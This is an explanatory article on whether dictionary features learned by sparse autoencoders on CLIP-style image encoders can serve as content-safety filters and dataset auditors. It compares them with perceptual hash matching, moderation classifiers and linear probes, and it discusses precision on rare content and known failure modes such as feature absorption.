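# Dictionary Features in Multimodal Encoders as Content-Safety Filters and Dataset Auditors

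## What dictionary features, moderation classifiers and hash matching are

Content moderation for images means finding the pictures that a law or a platform's rules prohibit among a much larger number of permitted ones. Online services do this with the pictures people upload. Developers of image models have the same problem with their training data, because they automatically collect hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, including pornography, gore and sometimes child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most moderation currently relies on two tools. Hash matching compares a file's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known prohibited files. A moderation classifier is a model that decides whether a picture falls in a prohibited category, even if nobody has looked at that picture before.

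Dictionary features are a newer candidate for filtering content and auditing datasets, and come from research into how neural networks represent things. A multimodal encoder is a model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. Dictionary learning splits each vector into a sum of a few directions, the dictionary features, some of which respond to something recognisable, such as beaches, dogs' noses or nudity. If one direction responds to nudity and little else, its strength on an image works as a nudity detector that nobody had to train on labelled pornography. Its average strength over a dataset would roughly indicate how much nudity the dataset contains. How useful this is depends on the detector's precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the category), its coverage (the range of harmful content it can detect, including kinds not seen before) and its evasion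 resistance (how well it works on content altered to avoid detection).

### CLIP and its embeddings

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the multimodal encoder behind much of the research on this subject. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and their accompanying text from the internet. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and image and text embeddings have the same length (512 or 768 numbers in commonly used versions).

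Training works on batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the networks produce $N$ image embeddings and $N$ text embeddings, all scaled to length one, and the training program computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and text $j$ for all $N^2$ combinations. Only $N$ of these are real pairs. The loss rewards high similarity for the real pairs relative to the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

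One fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The other is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The number $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how sharply differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. Nobody supplies categories at any point. Pictures of wounds end up near one another, and near text about wounds, because captions on the web tend to go with pictures in that way. So whatever CLIP represents about harmful content, it picked up from how people on the web happen to describe it. (SigLIP, a later encoder that also turns up in this research, uses a different loss to the same end.)

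Radford and colleagues turned embeddings into classifiers in two ways. The first needs no labelled images. It embeds a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns each image to the category whose sentence has the most similar embedding. The second is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to learn a weight for each number in the embedding and a cut-off. A linear probe takes little compute to train and often works well, so it is the natural baseline for a dictionary feature.

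Many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and pass one vector per patch, plus a summary vector (the class token), through a stack of layers. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that has twelve layers and divides each picture into 14 × 14 patches. A researcher can attach a dictionary to the final embedding or to these intermediate vectors, called activations, and the choice affects which features the dictionary finds. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes dictionaries at six of the 24 layers of a larger CLIP model, with colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle ones and whole scenes in the late ones. A filter for weapons and a filter for street violence might therefore work best at different layers.

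Splitting an embedding into a sum of parts makes sense only if embeddings behave additively. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. They put one picture in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, embedded the composite, and found the weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings that came closest to it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, so the composite's embedding was roughly the average of the other two. The match was far from perfect, with a cosine similarity of 0.76 between the weighted sum and the composite's actual embedding, where 1 would mean the same direction.

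### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the parts from data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard equations for language models, and Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, apply them to CLIP embeddings. An encoder turns the input vector $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code:

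$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the embedding space, that is, a dictionary feature. The matching entry $z_i$ is the feature's activation: how much of that direction this particular image contains. The code is much longer than the embedding. Zaigrajew and colleagues go from 768 numbers to 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576, and Lim and colleagues from 768 to 49,152. With that many directions available, the network could use thousands of them for every image, so the loss adds a penalty on the total activation:

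$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The TopK variant has no penalty, so its loss is the reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero: $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$.

Both recipes can cause a filter to miss content. The penalty pushes every activation towards zero, and Zaigrajew and colleagues note that this can lose subtle concepts, which in moderation might mean a small or half-hidden detail. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest features of each image. If $k$ is 32, a crowded street scene may well have 32 features stronger than the one for injury, which is then set to exactly zero even though the picture shows an injured person. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a looser rule that keeps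 the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that complicated inputs can use more than $k$ features. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this rule on CLIP with $k$ set to 20. Zaigrajew and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE trains with several values of $k$ at once, so that a few features give the coarse content of an image and further ones add detail.

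Some features, called dead features, never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no steps to prevent this, compared with 7% in their largest dictionary when they did.

Neither loss refers to harm or to any human category. An SAE learns a separate nudity feature only if that feature helps reconstruct the embeddings of its training images. Content that is rare in those images makes almost no difference to the loss, so the rarest harms seem the most likely to lack their own feature. This is a concern for the SAEs above that were trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs that is not representative of the web.

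A dictionary can also be built from a list of words and short phrases instead of learned. SpLiCE, for example, embeds 15,000 common words and phrases with CLIP's text encoder and uses the embeddings as the directions. For each image embedding $x$, a solver then looks for a few non-negative weights $w$ that make $\lVert Cw - x\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ small, where the columns of $C$ are the text embeddings. Every feature has a name from the start, and a moderator who needs another category can add the word. But such a dictionary covers only what its compilers included and what a short phrase can express, whereas a learned one can have a feature for a visual pattern that nobody has a word for.

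Matching pictures to words is also difficult because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in somewhat different regions of the shared space. Bhalla and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the vocabulary. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found the same split in learned dictionaries, where most concepts belong to images alone or text alone, with bridges linking the two. A dictionary may therefore have separate features for pictures of blood and the word "blood", even if the two are well connected.

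### From a feature to a filter

A moderator who wants to use a trained SAE to filter images of injury must first find which of its several thousand features, if any, responds to injury. This is fairly easy with some labelled pictures. The moderator runs pictures with and without injuries through the SAE and looks for the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) does for text. Using only the best feature as the classifier is called k=1 sparse probing, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses it to test how good an SAE is. *ESSI* (2026), which works on an image generator, compares patches rather than whole pictures. A segmentation model outlines the concept in each picture, and the patches inside the outline serve as positive examples and those outside as negative ones. This should help avoid the common mistake of picking a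 feature for hospital corridors because injured people are often in them.

Without labelled pictures, the moderator can search by text and compute the similarity between each feature's direction and the embedding of the word "injury". Every feature has a nearest word, however poor the fit, so Zaigrajew and colleagues accept a name only if its similarity is above 0.42 and at least twice that of the next best word. They allow one name per feature. In one of their dictionaries, 140 of 6,144 features passed. The others may still be meaningful, because the vocabulary was full of near-duplicates ("blue", "blau", "bleu"), and a feature for blue is unlikely to be twice as similar to one of these as to the next.

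After finding a candidate feature, by whatever method, someone has to look at the images that activate it most. Lim and colleagues keep these as the feature's reference images. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) give such images, with the active regions marked, to the language model GPT-4o and have it write a short description. This check is sensible but can mislead, because the top images show the feature at its strongest, while a filter's hard decisions concern images near the threshold, which may look quite different. Gao and colleagues discuss a text feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" seems like a good explanation because it fits all of those cases, but the feature is inactive for most uses of the word. Lim and colleagues also found a CLIP feature that responds to the written word MILK in a picture. A supposed injury feature could similarly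 be reacting partly to text in the image.

The SAE in this example works on patches, so it gives 196 readings of the feature for one 14 × 14 picture, but the filter needs a single number. Choi and Lim take the average. Lim and colleagues count the patches above a small threshold. A text experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, took the maximum. Suppose a wound covers four patches with an activation of 5 each and the rest are at zero. The average is 20/196, or about 0.10, while the count is 4 and the maximum is 5. A picture with a faint 0.1 on every patch, perhaps from reddish light, has almost the same average but a maximum fifty times lower. The average describes what a picture is mostly about. The maximum seems better for detecting a small prohibited detail, though a single stray patch can then set off the filter. The patch readings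 can also be laid over the picture as a heat map, as in *CFM* (2026), to show a human reviewer where the supposed injury is.

The filter flags a picture if its pooled activation exceeds a threshold $t$. A lower $t$ catches more real cases but also flags more harmless pictures. Setting $t$ soundly requires labelled examples, even for a filter built without them. The SAE's settings affect the same trade-off. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data with known true features, allowing more active features per input finds more of the true cases but makes the flags less reliable.

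One feature will rarely match a whole policy category. Injury, for example, might be spread over features for blood, bandages, surgery and Halloween make-up. The simplest way to combine features is to flag a picture if any of them exceeds its threshold, but this also combines their false alarms. Another way is to train a probe on several features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* selects the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then fits a probe on only those.

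Reports that "SAE features detect" something can mean a feature as it stands or a classifier trained on many features, and the two are quite different. Take a single feature on a single embedding, with ReLU and a threshold $t$ of zero or more. The rule $z_i > t$ then works out as

$$w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i > t$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix and $b_i$ its offset. This is exactly the form of a linear probe. The weights just come from somewhere else: a probe gets them from labels, a feature from the task of reconstruction. So a single feature cannot draw any boundary that a linear probe could not, and the probe has the advantage of fitting its boundary to the category in question. In return, the feature needs few labels and may be something a person can inspect. A classifier trained on many features gives up part of that bargain. It depends on labels as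 much as a probe does, and although the ReLU step makes it somewhat more flexible, a person can read its weights only as far as the features behind them have trustworthy names.

### Hashes

A hash function turns a file into a short string of bits. Hash matching compares these strings, so scanning requires no judgement about content. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, identical files produce identical strings, but changing a single pixel produces an unrelated string. Matching on cryptographic hashes therefore finds exact copies with almost no false alarms but misses resized copies.

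A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks, so it changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, describe three such hashes: Microsoft's PhotoDNA with 1,152 bits, Meta's PDQ with 256 and Apple's NeuralHash with 96. They measure the distance between two hashes as the share of bits that differ. Citing earlier measurements, they report that many ordinary edits leave this distance below 0.1, while most pairs of distinct images are more than 0.3 apart. For PDQ, these distances correspond to about 25 and 77 differing bits. A service sets its threshold between them and treats any picture whose hash is closer than that to a listed hash as a match. A higher threshold catches more heavily edited copies but is also more likely to match unrelated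 pictures.

Reviewers confirm that a file is prohibited and add its hash to a list, which organisations can share without sharing the pictures. Hash matching is fast enough to scan training collections as well as uploads, as Amazon's 2025 scan of its AI training data shows. However, it detects only "known" CSAM, meaning files already on a hash list, and cannot tell any other ("new") CSAM from a harmless photograph. Unlike perceptual hashes, embeddings place separate photographs of the same kind of scene close together.

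### Moderation classifiers

Moderation classifiers can assess new material, but they make mistakes. The traditional type is an image network that learns a fixed list of categories from labelled examples. NudeNet, for example, is widely used to detect nudity. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that such a network is tied to its categories and must be retrained when the definition of harm changes.

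Another type puts a small classifier, or "head", on top of CLIP embeddings. The head can be as simple as a linear probe, and developers train only the head on labels, leaving the encoder unchanged. A developer who has already computed embeddings for a whole dataset can therefore add a category with very little computation, since one linear head on a 768-number embedding takes 768 multiplications per image. Neither a head nor a dictionary on the same embedding can recover information the embedding has lost, so the two will probably share some blind spots.

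Vision-language models, which take in an image and text and write an answer, are the newest type. The moderator writes the rule in plain language, and the model classifies the image as breaking it or not. This is far more expensive per image but much easier to adapt to different policies, and labels can vary widely between policies. Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, from one that treats all expression as safe to one that forbids a kiss, and the share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. They also found that existing models of this type, after training on a single policy, did much worse under others, so including a policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model follows it.

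Filters built from dictionary features also depend on policy. An SAE may have a feature for bare skin, but it doesn't determine whether a Renaissance painting or a photograph of breastfeeding breaks the rules. Someone makes that decision by choosing the features and setting the thresholds. Because error rates are calculated by comparing a filter's output with someone's labels, the same feature can score well under one platform's policy and badly under another's.

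### Precision and the problem of rare content

Four quantities describe how a filter does on a collection. Recall, $r$, is the share of the items truly in the category that the filter flags. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Prevalence, $\pi$, is the share of all items that are truly in the category. Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly in it, follows from the other three:

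$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Take a billion images with 1,000 true cases among them, and a filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter flags 900 of the true cases. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 images, which comes to about a million. Precision is 900 divided by roughly 1,000,900, or 0.09%. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each flag would need about 2,800 hours to find the 900. The same filter looks excellent where the content is common:

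| True cases among a billion images | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million (half) | 450 million | 500,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 million (1%) | 9 million | 990,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 (one in a million) | 900 | about 1 million | 0.09% |

Many test sets resemble the top row more than the bottom one, so a benchmark's precision figure means little unless the test set's prevalence is also reported.

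For half the flags to be right in the rare case, there could be only 900 false flags, equal to the number of correct ones. That requires a false-positive rate of 900 / 999,999,000, or about 9 in 10 million, which is about 1,100 times lower than 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that, a tester would have to run about 3.3 million harmless images without a false flag.

Running a second filter on the flagged images helps, but how much depends on whether the two filters make different mistakes. If the second had the same error rates and erred independently, it would leave 810 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 45%. If a dictionary feature and a CLIP head share an embedding, their errors are probably far from independent. Hash matching against a carefully checked list, with a strict threshold, is better suited to this end of the scale because unrelated pictures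 rarely have hashes close to a listed one.

### Filtering and auditing

Filtering requires a decision on each item: the picture stays or it goes. A dataset audit, a systematic examination of what a collection contains and how often, can often manage with counts, or with a sample for people to review. Mistakes about individual pictures then matter less, provided the auditor knows roughly how common they are. If a filter flags a share $q$ of a collection, the prevalence is

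$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose a classifier flags 3% of the images, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The estimated share of images that truly belong to the category is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%, even though roughly a third of the flags are wrong. Dictionary features also allow a rougher measure that needs no threshold. Choi and Lim describe a dataset by each concept's average activation across the images. This average can show that one class of pictures contains far more beaches than another, but it cannot distinguish a few strong activations from many weak ones.

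Counting fails for rare content much as filtering does. In the billion-image example, an auditor who put the false-positive rate at 0.101% when it was really 0.100% would be off by about 11,000 images, eleven times the true number. Reviewing a sample of the flags works better. Among 10,000 flagged images drawn at random, a reviewer should find about nine true cases, which suggests about 900 among all the flags, with a plausible range of around 400 to 1,700. The sample doesn't show how many cases the filter missed, so the auditor still needs a separate estimate of recall. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so auditors generally have to leave the confirmation of suspected files to the few organisations that may lawfully handle them.

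## Inspection studies: whether harmful concepts have features of their own

At least one CLIP dictionary contains features for harmful content. In June 2024 the developer of a public library of CLIP features reported finding some for nudity, kink, and sickness and injury. The library's dictionary came from an SAE trained on the embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Of its roughly 163,000 possible features, about 58,000 (35%) activated on at least one picture. It is encouraging that features for harmful content appeared even though ImageNet is mostly photographs of objects.

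The developer tested what features stood for by raising one feature's activation in the embedding of a standard picture and having an image generator draw the result. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 such images clearly showed the intended change. However, the developer had set the activations to 7.5 times the highest value seen on real pictures, so the test does not show what a feature means near a filter's threshold.

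The library's automatic labels did less well. Google's Gemini model wrote a description of each feature, and a reviewer rated 63% of a sample of 200 as good or great. Gemini had labelled one feature "Harmful stereotypes", but a visitor reported that it responded to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses. A moderator who chose features by label alone might have blocked those pictures. The developer gave no precision or recall for the nudity and injury features, so the library shows that they exist but not how accurately they detect such content.

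### Named features and focused features

Stricter naming leaves far fewer features to choose from. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who name a feature only if it closely matches one word and no other word comes close, found over 120 named concepts in their Matryoshka dictionaries, including smiles, groups of three, lights in darkness and Germany. The number of named features fell from 140 to 121 when the dictionary grew from 6,144 features to 24,576. The training method mattered more than size, since at 6,144 features a TopK SAE produced 238 named features and an SAE with a weak sparsity penalty produced eight.

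A search by name could therefore miss an injury feature because of the recipe or the word list, even if CLIP represents injuries well. The list contained only single words common in web captions, so it had no accurate name for a category that takes a phrase to describe, such as gunshot wounds.

A feature can also have a clear subject without having a name. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces a score for how clear that subject is. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, measures how similar each pair of pictures is. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the feature. A feature that responds only to close-ups of koalas scores about 0.9, and one that responds to phones, rulers and parrots scores near zero.

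The researchers checked the score against the judgement of crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. Each of 1,000 questions showed the 16 pictures that most strongly activated one feature and the 16 that most strongly activated another. Three of the 71 participants answered each question, choosing the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two features' scores were within 0.1 of each other, close to the 50% expected by chance, but it rose above 90% for large differences.

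By this measure, SAE features are much more focused than CLIP's own neurons, the individual numbers in its vectors. The best features in the largest dictionaries reached the maximum of 1.00, while the best neuron reached 0.01. The average feature scored much lower than the best ones, with averages from 0.12 to 0.23 across dictionaries for CLIP's final embedding.

Moderation, however, needs features that cover a harmful concept as well as focus on it. Nobody in the study had to say what a feature represented or check whether it also activated on other pictures of the same thing. A feature that responds only to close-ups of stitched cuts would get an excellent score but miss nearly every other injury. A broader feature that catches burns, bruises and broken limbs may even score lower, because pictures of those injuries look less alike.

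### Tests against human annotations

Checking for missed pictures requires labels that do not depend on the feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used two collections that people had already labelled: CUB, which has bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of these pictures. They then counted a feature as on if its activation was above zero, and compared this with the labels using the F1 score:

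$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a narrow feature that flags few of the relevant pictures gets a low score even if every picture it flags is correct.

Small groups of features consistently beat the best single feature. To build a group, the researchers picked the feature that best matched the label, with more weight on precision than on recall. They then set aside the labelled pictures it had detected and looked for another feature to detect the rest, using up to three features in all. A group counted as active if any of its features was active. But groups performed well below linear probes on the bird attributes, so CLIP's embeddings held information about those attributes that the features had not isolated.

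A group's performance depends heavily on how its features are chosen. On COCO, with a Matryoshka dictionary of 256 features, combining the ten features that individually matched best gave an F1 only 0.08 above that of an untrained SAE. The margin was 0.34 when each feature was chosen to cover what the others had missed. A moderator who collects every feature that looks vaguely related to injury is using something close to the first method.

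A feature can also match a label for the wrong reason. In one dictionary, the feature that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball. To detect such errors, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make copies of photographs with one thing changed. After removing bad edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. In the scenes, the edit removed one kind of object, so a feature that really detects that object should stop activating.

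Features that match the labels better do not always respond better to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, agreement with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Features matched to things the edit had not changed still switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, and some of the switches may be tiny changes around zero, but the rates would be rather high for a filter.

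In the same study, the average focus score barely changed when the researchers replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one, or even with random activations. A respectable average is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. This doesn't contradict the Mechanical Turk results, which concerned the ranking of individual features.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation of a feature predicts when it activates. They trained SAEs on patches from three image encoders, including SigLIP. For each feature they examined, one model described in words the parts of the pictures that activated it most strongly. A language model guessed from five of these pictures what the feature represented, then predicted its activations on ten other pictures, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random.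 The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset, the average score was between 0.02 and 0.43, even though every SAE captured at least 89% of the variation in its inputs. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that anyone can say what the features mean. Neither the focus score nor any other standard measure correlated strongly with the prediction score.

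The low scores partly reflect the method, since turning a patch into a caption loses visual detail. The human check was also small, covering two features and 14 pictures. Survey participants did the same task, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The result is better taken as a reason not to trust a plausible label than as an estimate of how many features are meaningless.

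### Whether a second dictionary has the same features

Training an SAE begins from random numbers, and different random numbers can lead to different dictionaries. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured this by training each kind of SAE three times on the same ImageNet pictures. They paired the features from any two runs so as to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity of the paired directions. Identical dictionaries would score 1. The results for CLIP, averaged over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, were:

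| Method | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.37 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 |
| TopK | 0.67 |
| ConSDL, their new method | 0.78 |

ConSDL replaces the SAE's encoder with a search for the few activations that best reconstruct each picture's embedding. This is slower but provides better activations for learning the dictionary. With a dictionary of 12,288 features, ConSDL learned about 9,000 that were consistent across runs (a similarity above 0.7), compared with about 4,000 for a standard ReLU SAE.

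Individual features vary widely around these averages. Some return almost unchanged in every run, while the least consistent TopK features had counterparts that responded to unrelated pictures. Choi and colleagues did not test harmful categories, so it is unknown whether the features for nudity or injury are among the stable ones. Until someone tests them, a moderator who finds a useful feature should keep the dictionary it came from, because retraining might lose the feature or change what it responds to enough that the old threshold no longer works. Similarly, two auditors using a tool such as ConceptScope can safely compare their figures only if they use the same dictionary.

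### Local details and whole scenes

Even a stable feature with a sensible label may respond to something other than the object in the label. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a "dog" feature, which might respond to the whole animal or mainly to the texture of fur. Similarly, an injury feature that responded to anything red and wet would also flag images of raw meat at a butcher's counter.

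Ro and colleagues' test takes the five pictures that activate a feature most strongly and cuts two overlapping crops from each, one shifted by a single patch across and down. The patches in the overlap contain the same pixels in both crops, but their position in the crop and their surroundings differ. A feature's activations should stay in place if it responds to a local detail, but may jump elsewhere if it depends on the whole scene. The test measures how far the activation would have to move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, divides that distance by the diagonal of the overlap, and averages the result over the five pictures.

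In three CLIP models, most features moved little, but distinct clusters of features moved a lot. The researchers link these clusters to a known quirk of large vision transformers, which use some patches, often in dull background areas, to store information about the whole picture. In one of the models, attention to such patches shifted by an average of 5.4 patch widths between the two crops, compared with 2.5 for other patches.

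Both kinds of feature could be useful in moderation. One that depends on the whole scene might recognise street violence better than any local feature could. But its heat map would be a poor guide for a human reviewer, because it might highlight an empty patch of wall. The test also doesn't show whether a feature's label is right, since a feature for fur and a feature for red stains would both pass as stable and local.

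### How a harmful category can lack a usable feature

Inactive features are the most visible gap in a dictionary, though probably the least serious. The developer of the 2024 library suspected that its roughly 105,000 inactive features came from too little training, and Zaigrajew and colleagues reduced the share of inactive features to below 1% with Matryoshka SAEs. A feature may also look inactive only because none of the pictures used for inspection activate it. If an SAE learned a feature for a rare kind of injury from web images, an inspector who ran the SAE on pictures of household objects would find none that activated the feature and might discard it.

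Splitting, where a dictionary divides one concept among several features, is harder to deal with. Choi and colleagues found that one Golden Retriever feature in a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 features corresponded to six in a dictionary of 12,288, covering things such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. For any two of the six, between 32% and 50% of the pictures that activated either one activated both, so a filter using only one would miss many retrievers. The standard ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same broad retriever feature at both sizes, so ConSDL, the most consistent method between runs, also split this concept the most. If injury splits in the same way, a moderator can choose more precisely what to block but has to find all the features.

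In feature absorption, a general feature stays silent on some cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. The sparsity penalty can encourage this. Suppose the embedding of a picture of a burn contains equal amounts of a general injury direction $g$ and a burn direction $b$, which are perpendicular and have length one. The SAE can represent it in two ways:

$$x = 1\cdot g + 1\cdot b \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{g+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

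Both reconstruct the embedding perfectly. The first uses two features with a total activation of 2, and the second uses one feature with an activation of about 1.41, so the second has a lower penalty. With TopK, the second also leaves room for another feature. Training therefore favors a burn feature that already includes injury, and a general injury feature that switches off for burns. If burns made up a fifth of all injury pictures, the general feature could never have a recall above 80%, whatever its threshold. The pictures that activate it most strongly would still all show injuries, so an inspector would see nothing wrong. Klotz and colleagues list absorption among the known failures of SAEs, but nobody seems to have measured how often it affects harmful categories in CLIP.

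Finally, a dictionary may have no feature for a concept because its training pictures contained too few examples. Klotz and colleagues saw this with birds that have purple underparts, which are rare in their collection. None of the four pictures that most strongly activated the best-matching features showed such a bird. Choi and colleagues found a similar weakness in artificial data, where they knew the true features. Existing SAEs recovered these features less well when there were more of them and when some were much rarer than others. Even when all features were equally common, increasing their number could cause failure. The average similarity between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones was 0.98 with 3,072 features, but 0.18 with 12,288.

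Harmful content is especially likely to be rare in the training pictures, because people who compile image collections often remove it. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures from which Google's researchers had removed anything flagged by a pornography detector. Most of the other SAEs discussed here were trained on ImageNet or on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. CLIP was trained on a far wider range of pictures, so it may represent a harm for which these dictionaries have no feature. The obvious remedy is to train the SAE on less filtered pictures, but researchers cannot lawfully do this with CSAM.

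### Why the strongest pictures cannot reveal recall

Inspecting the pictures that activate a feature most strongly can show that the dictionary has a feature for, say, some injuries, but not how many injuries the feature misses, because the inspector never sees the missed pictures. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 pictures of injuries and a feature activates on 500 pictures, all of them injuries. Every picture the inspector sees will show an injury, but the feature's recall will be 5%.

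Results for ordinary categories suggest that this gap is large in practice. Choi and colleagues took the best single feature for each category in six collections covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial emotions, and measured its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the feature ranks every true case above everything else. The average was between 0.42 and 0.52 for six of the seven methods they tried on CLIP, using dictionaries of 12,288 features. That is far better than chance for categories this rare, but even the best feature for a well-photographed subject usually misses many true cases or raises many false alarms.

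Measuring the recall of a nudity or injury feature would require a set of labelled pictures chosen without using that feature. The set would also have to cover the whole category, including the small, partly hidden and unusual cases that rarely appear among the pictures that activate the feature most strongly.

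## Classification experiments: features compared with ordinary probes

A moderator with a labelled set of pictures can filter for nudity or injury with a dictionary feature or with a linear probe trained on the same labels and activations. If the probe does better, there is little reason to filter with the feature. In most careful comparisons the probe does at least as well, though features have proved useful for finding out why a classifier goes wrong.

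Nearly all of these experiments are on language models. A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. A classifier needs one vector per prompt. Researchers either use the last token's vector, which can contain information from all earlier tokens, or pool across tokens as an image filter does across patches, for example by taking each feature's maximum.

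Most of the studies score classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUC does not depend on how common harmful examples are, so a classifier with a high AUC can still have very poor precision when they are rare. If the AUC is 0.99 and there are a million harmless pictures, an average of 10,000 of them rank above each harmful one.

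### Text classifiers under ordinary conditions

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described Anthropic's attempts to detect harmful prompts about bioweapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained one linear classifier on SAE features and another on raw activations, first for a small 18-layer model and then for Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of a million features. They added biology text to the SAEs' training data to get more detailed biology features. On synthetic prompts, the feature classifiers matched or slightly beat the raw-activation classifiers, provided the researchers took each feature's maximum over the prompt. On prompts written by people, the raw-activation classifier for Sonnet did slightly better.

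The human-written prompts are closer to what a moderator faces. Bricken and colleagues suspected that taking maxima had let the classifier fit quirks of the synthetic data, since it gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They also asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

In 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, each of which posed a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. It tested whether the probes would help an imagined practitioner who already had five ordinary kinds of classifier, from logistic regression (a standard linear probe) to small neural networks. For each dataset, the practitioner picked the method that did best on validation data and applied it to test data. When SAE probes were added to the options, the practitioner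 picked one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

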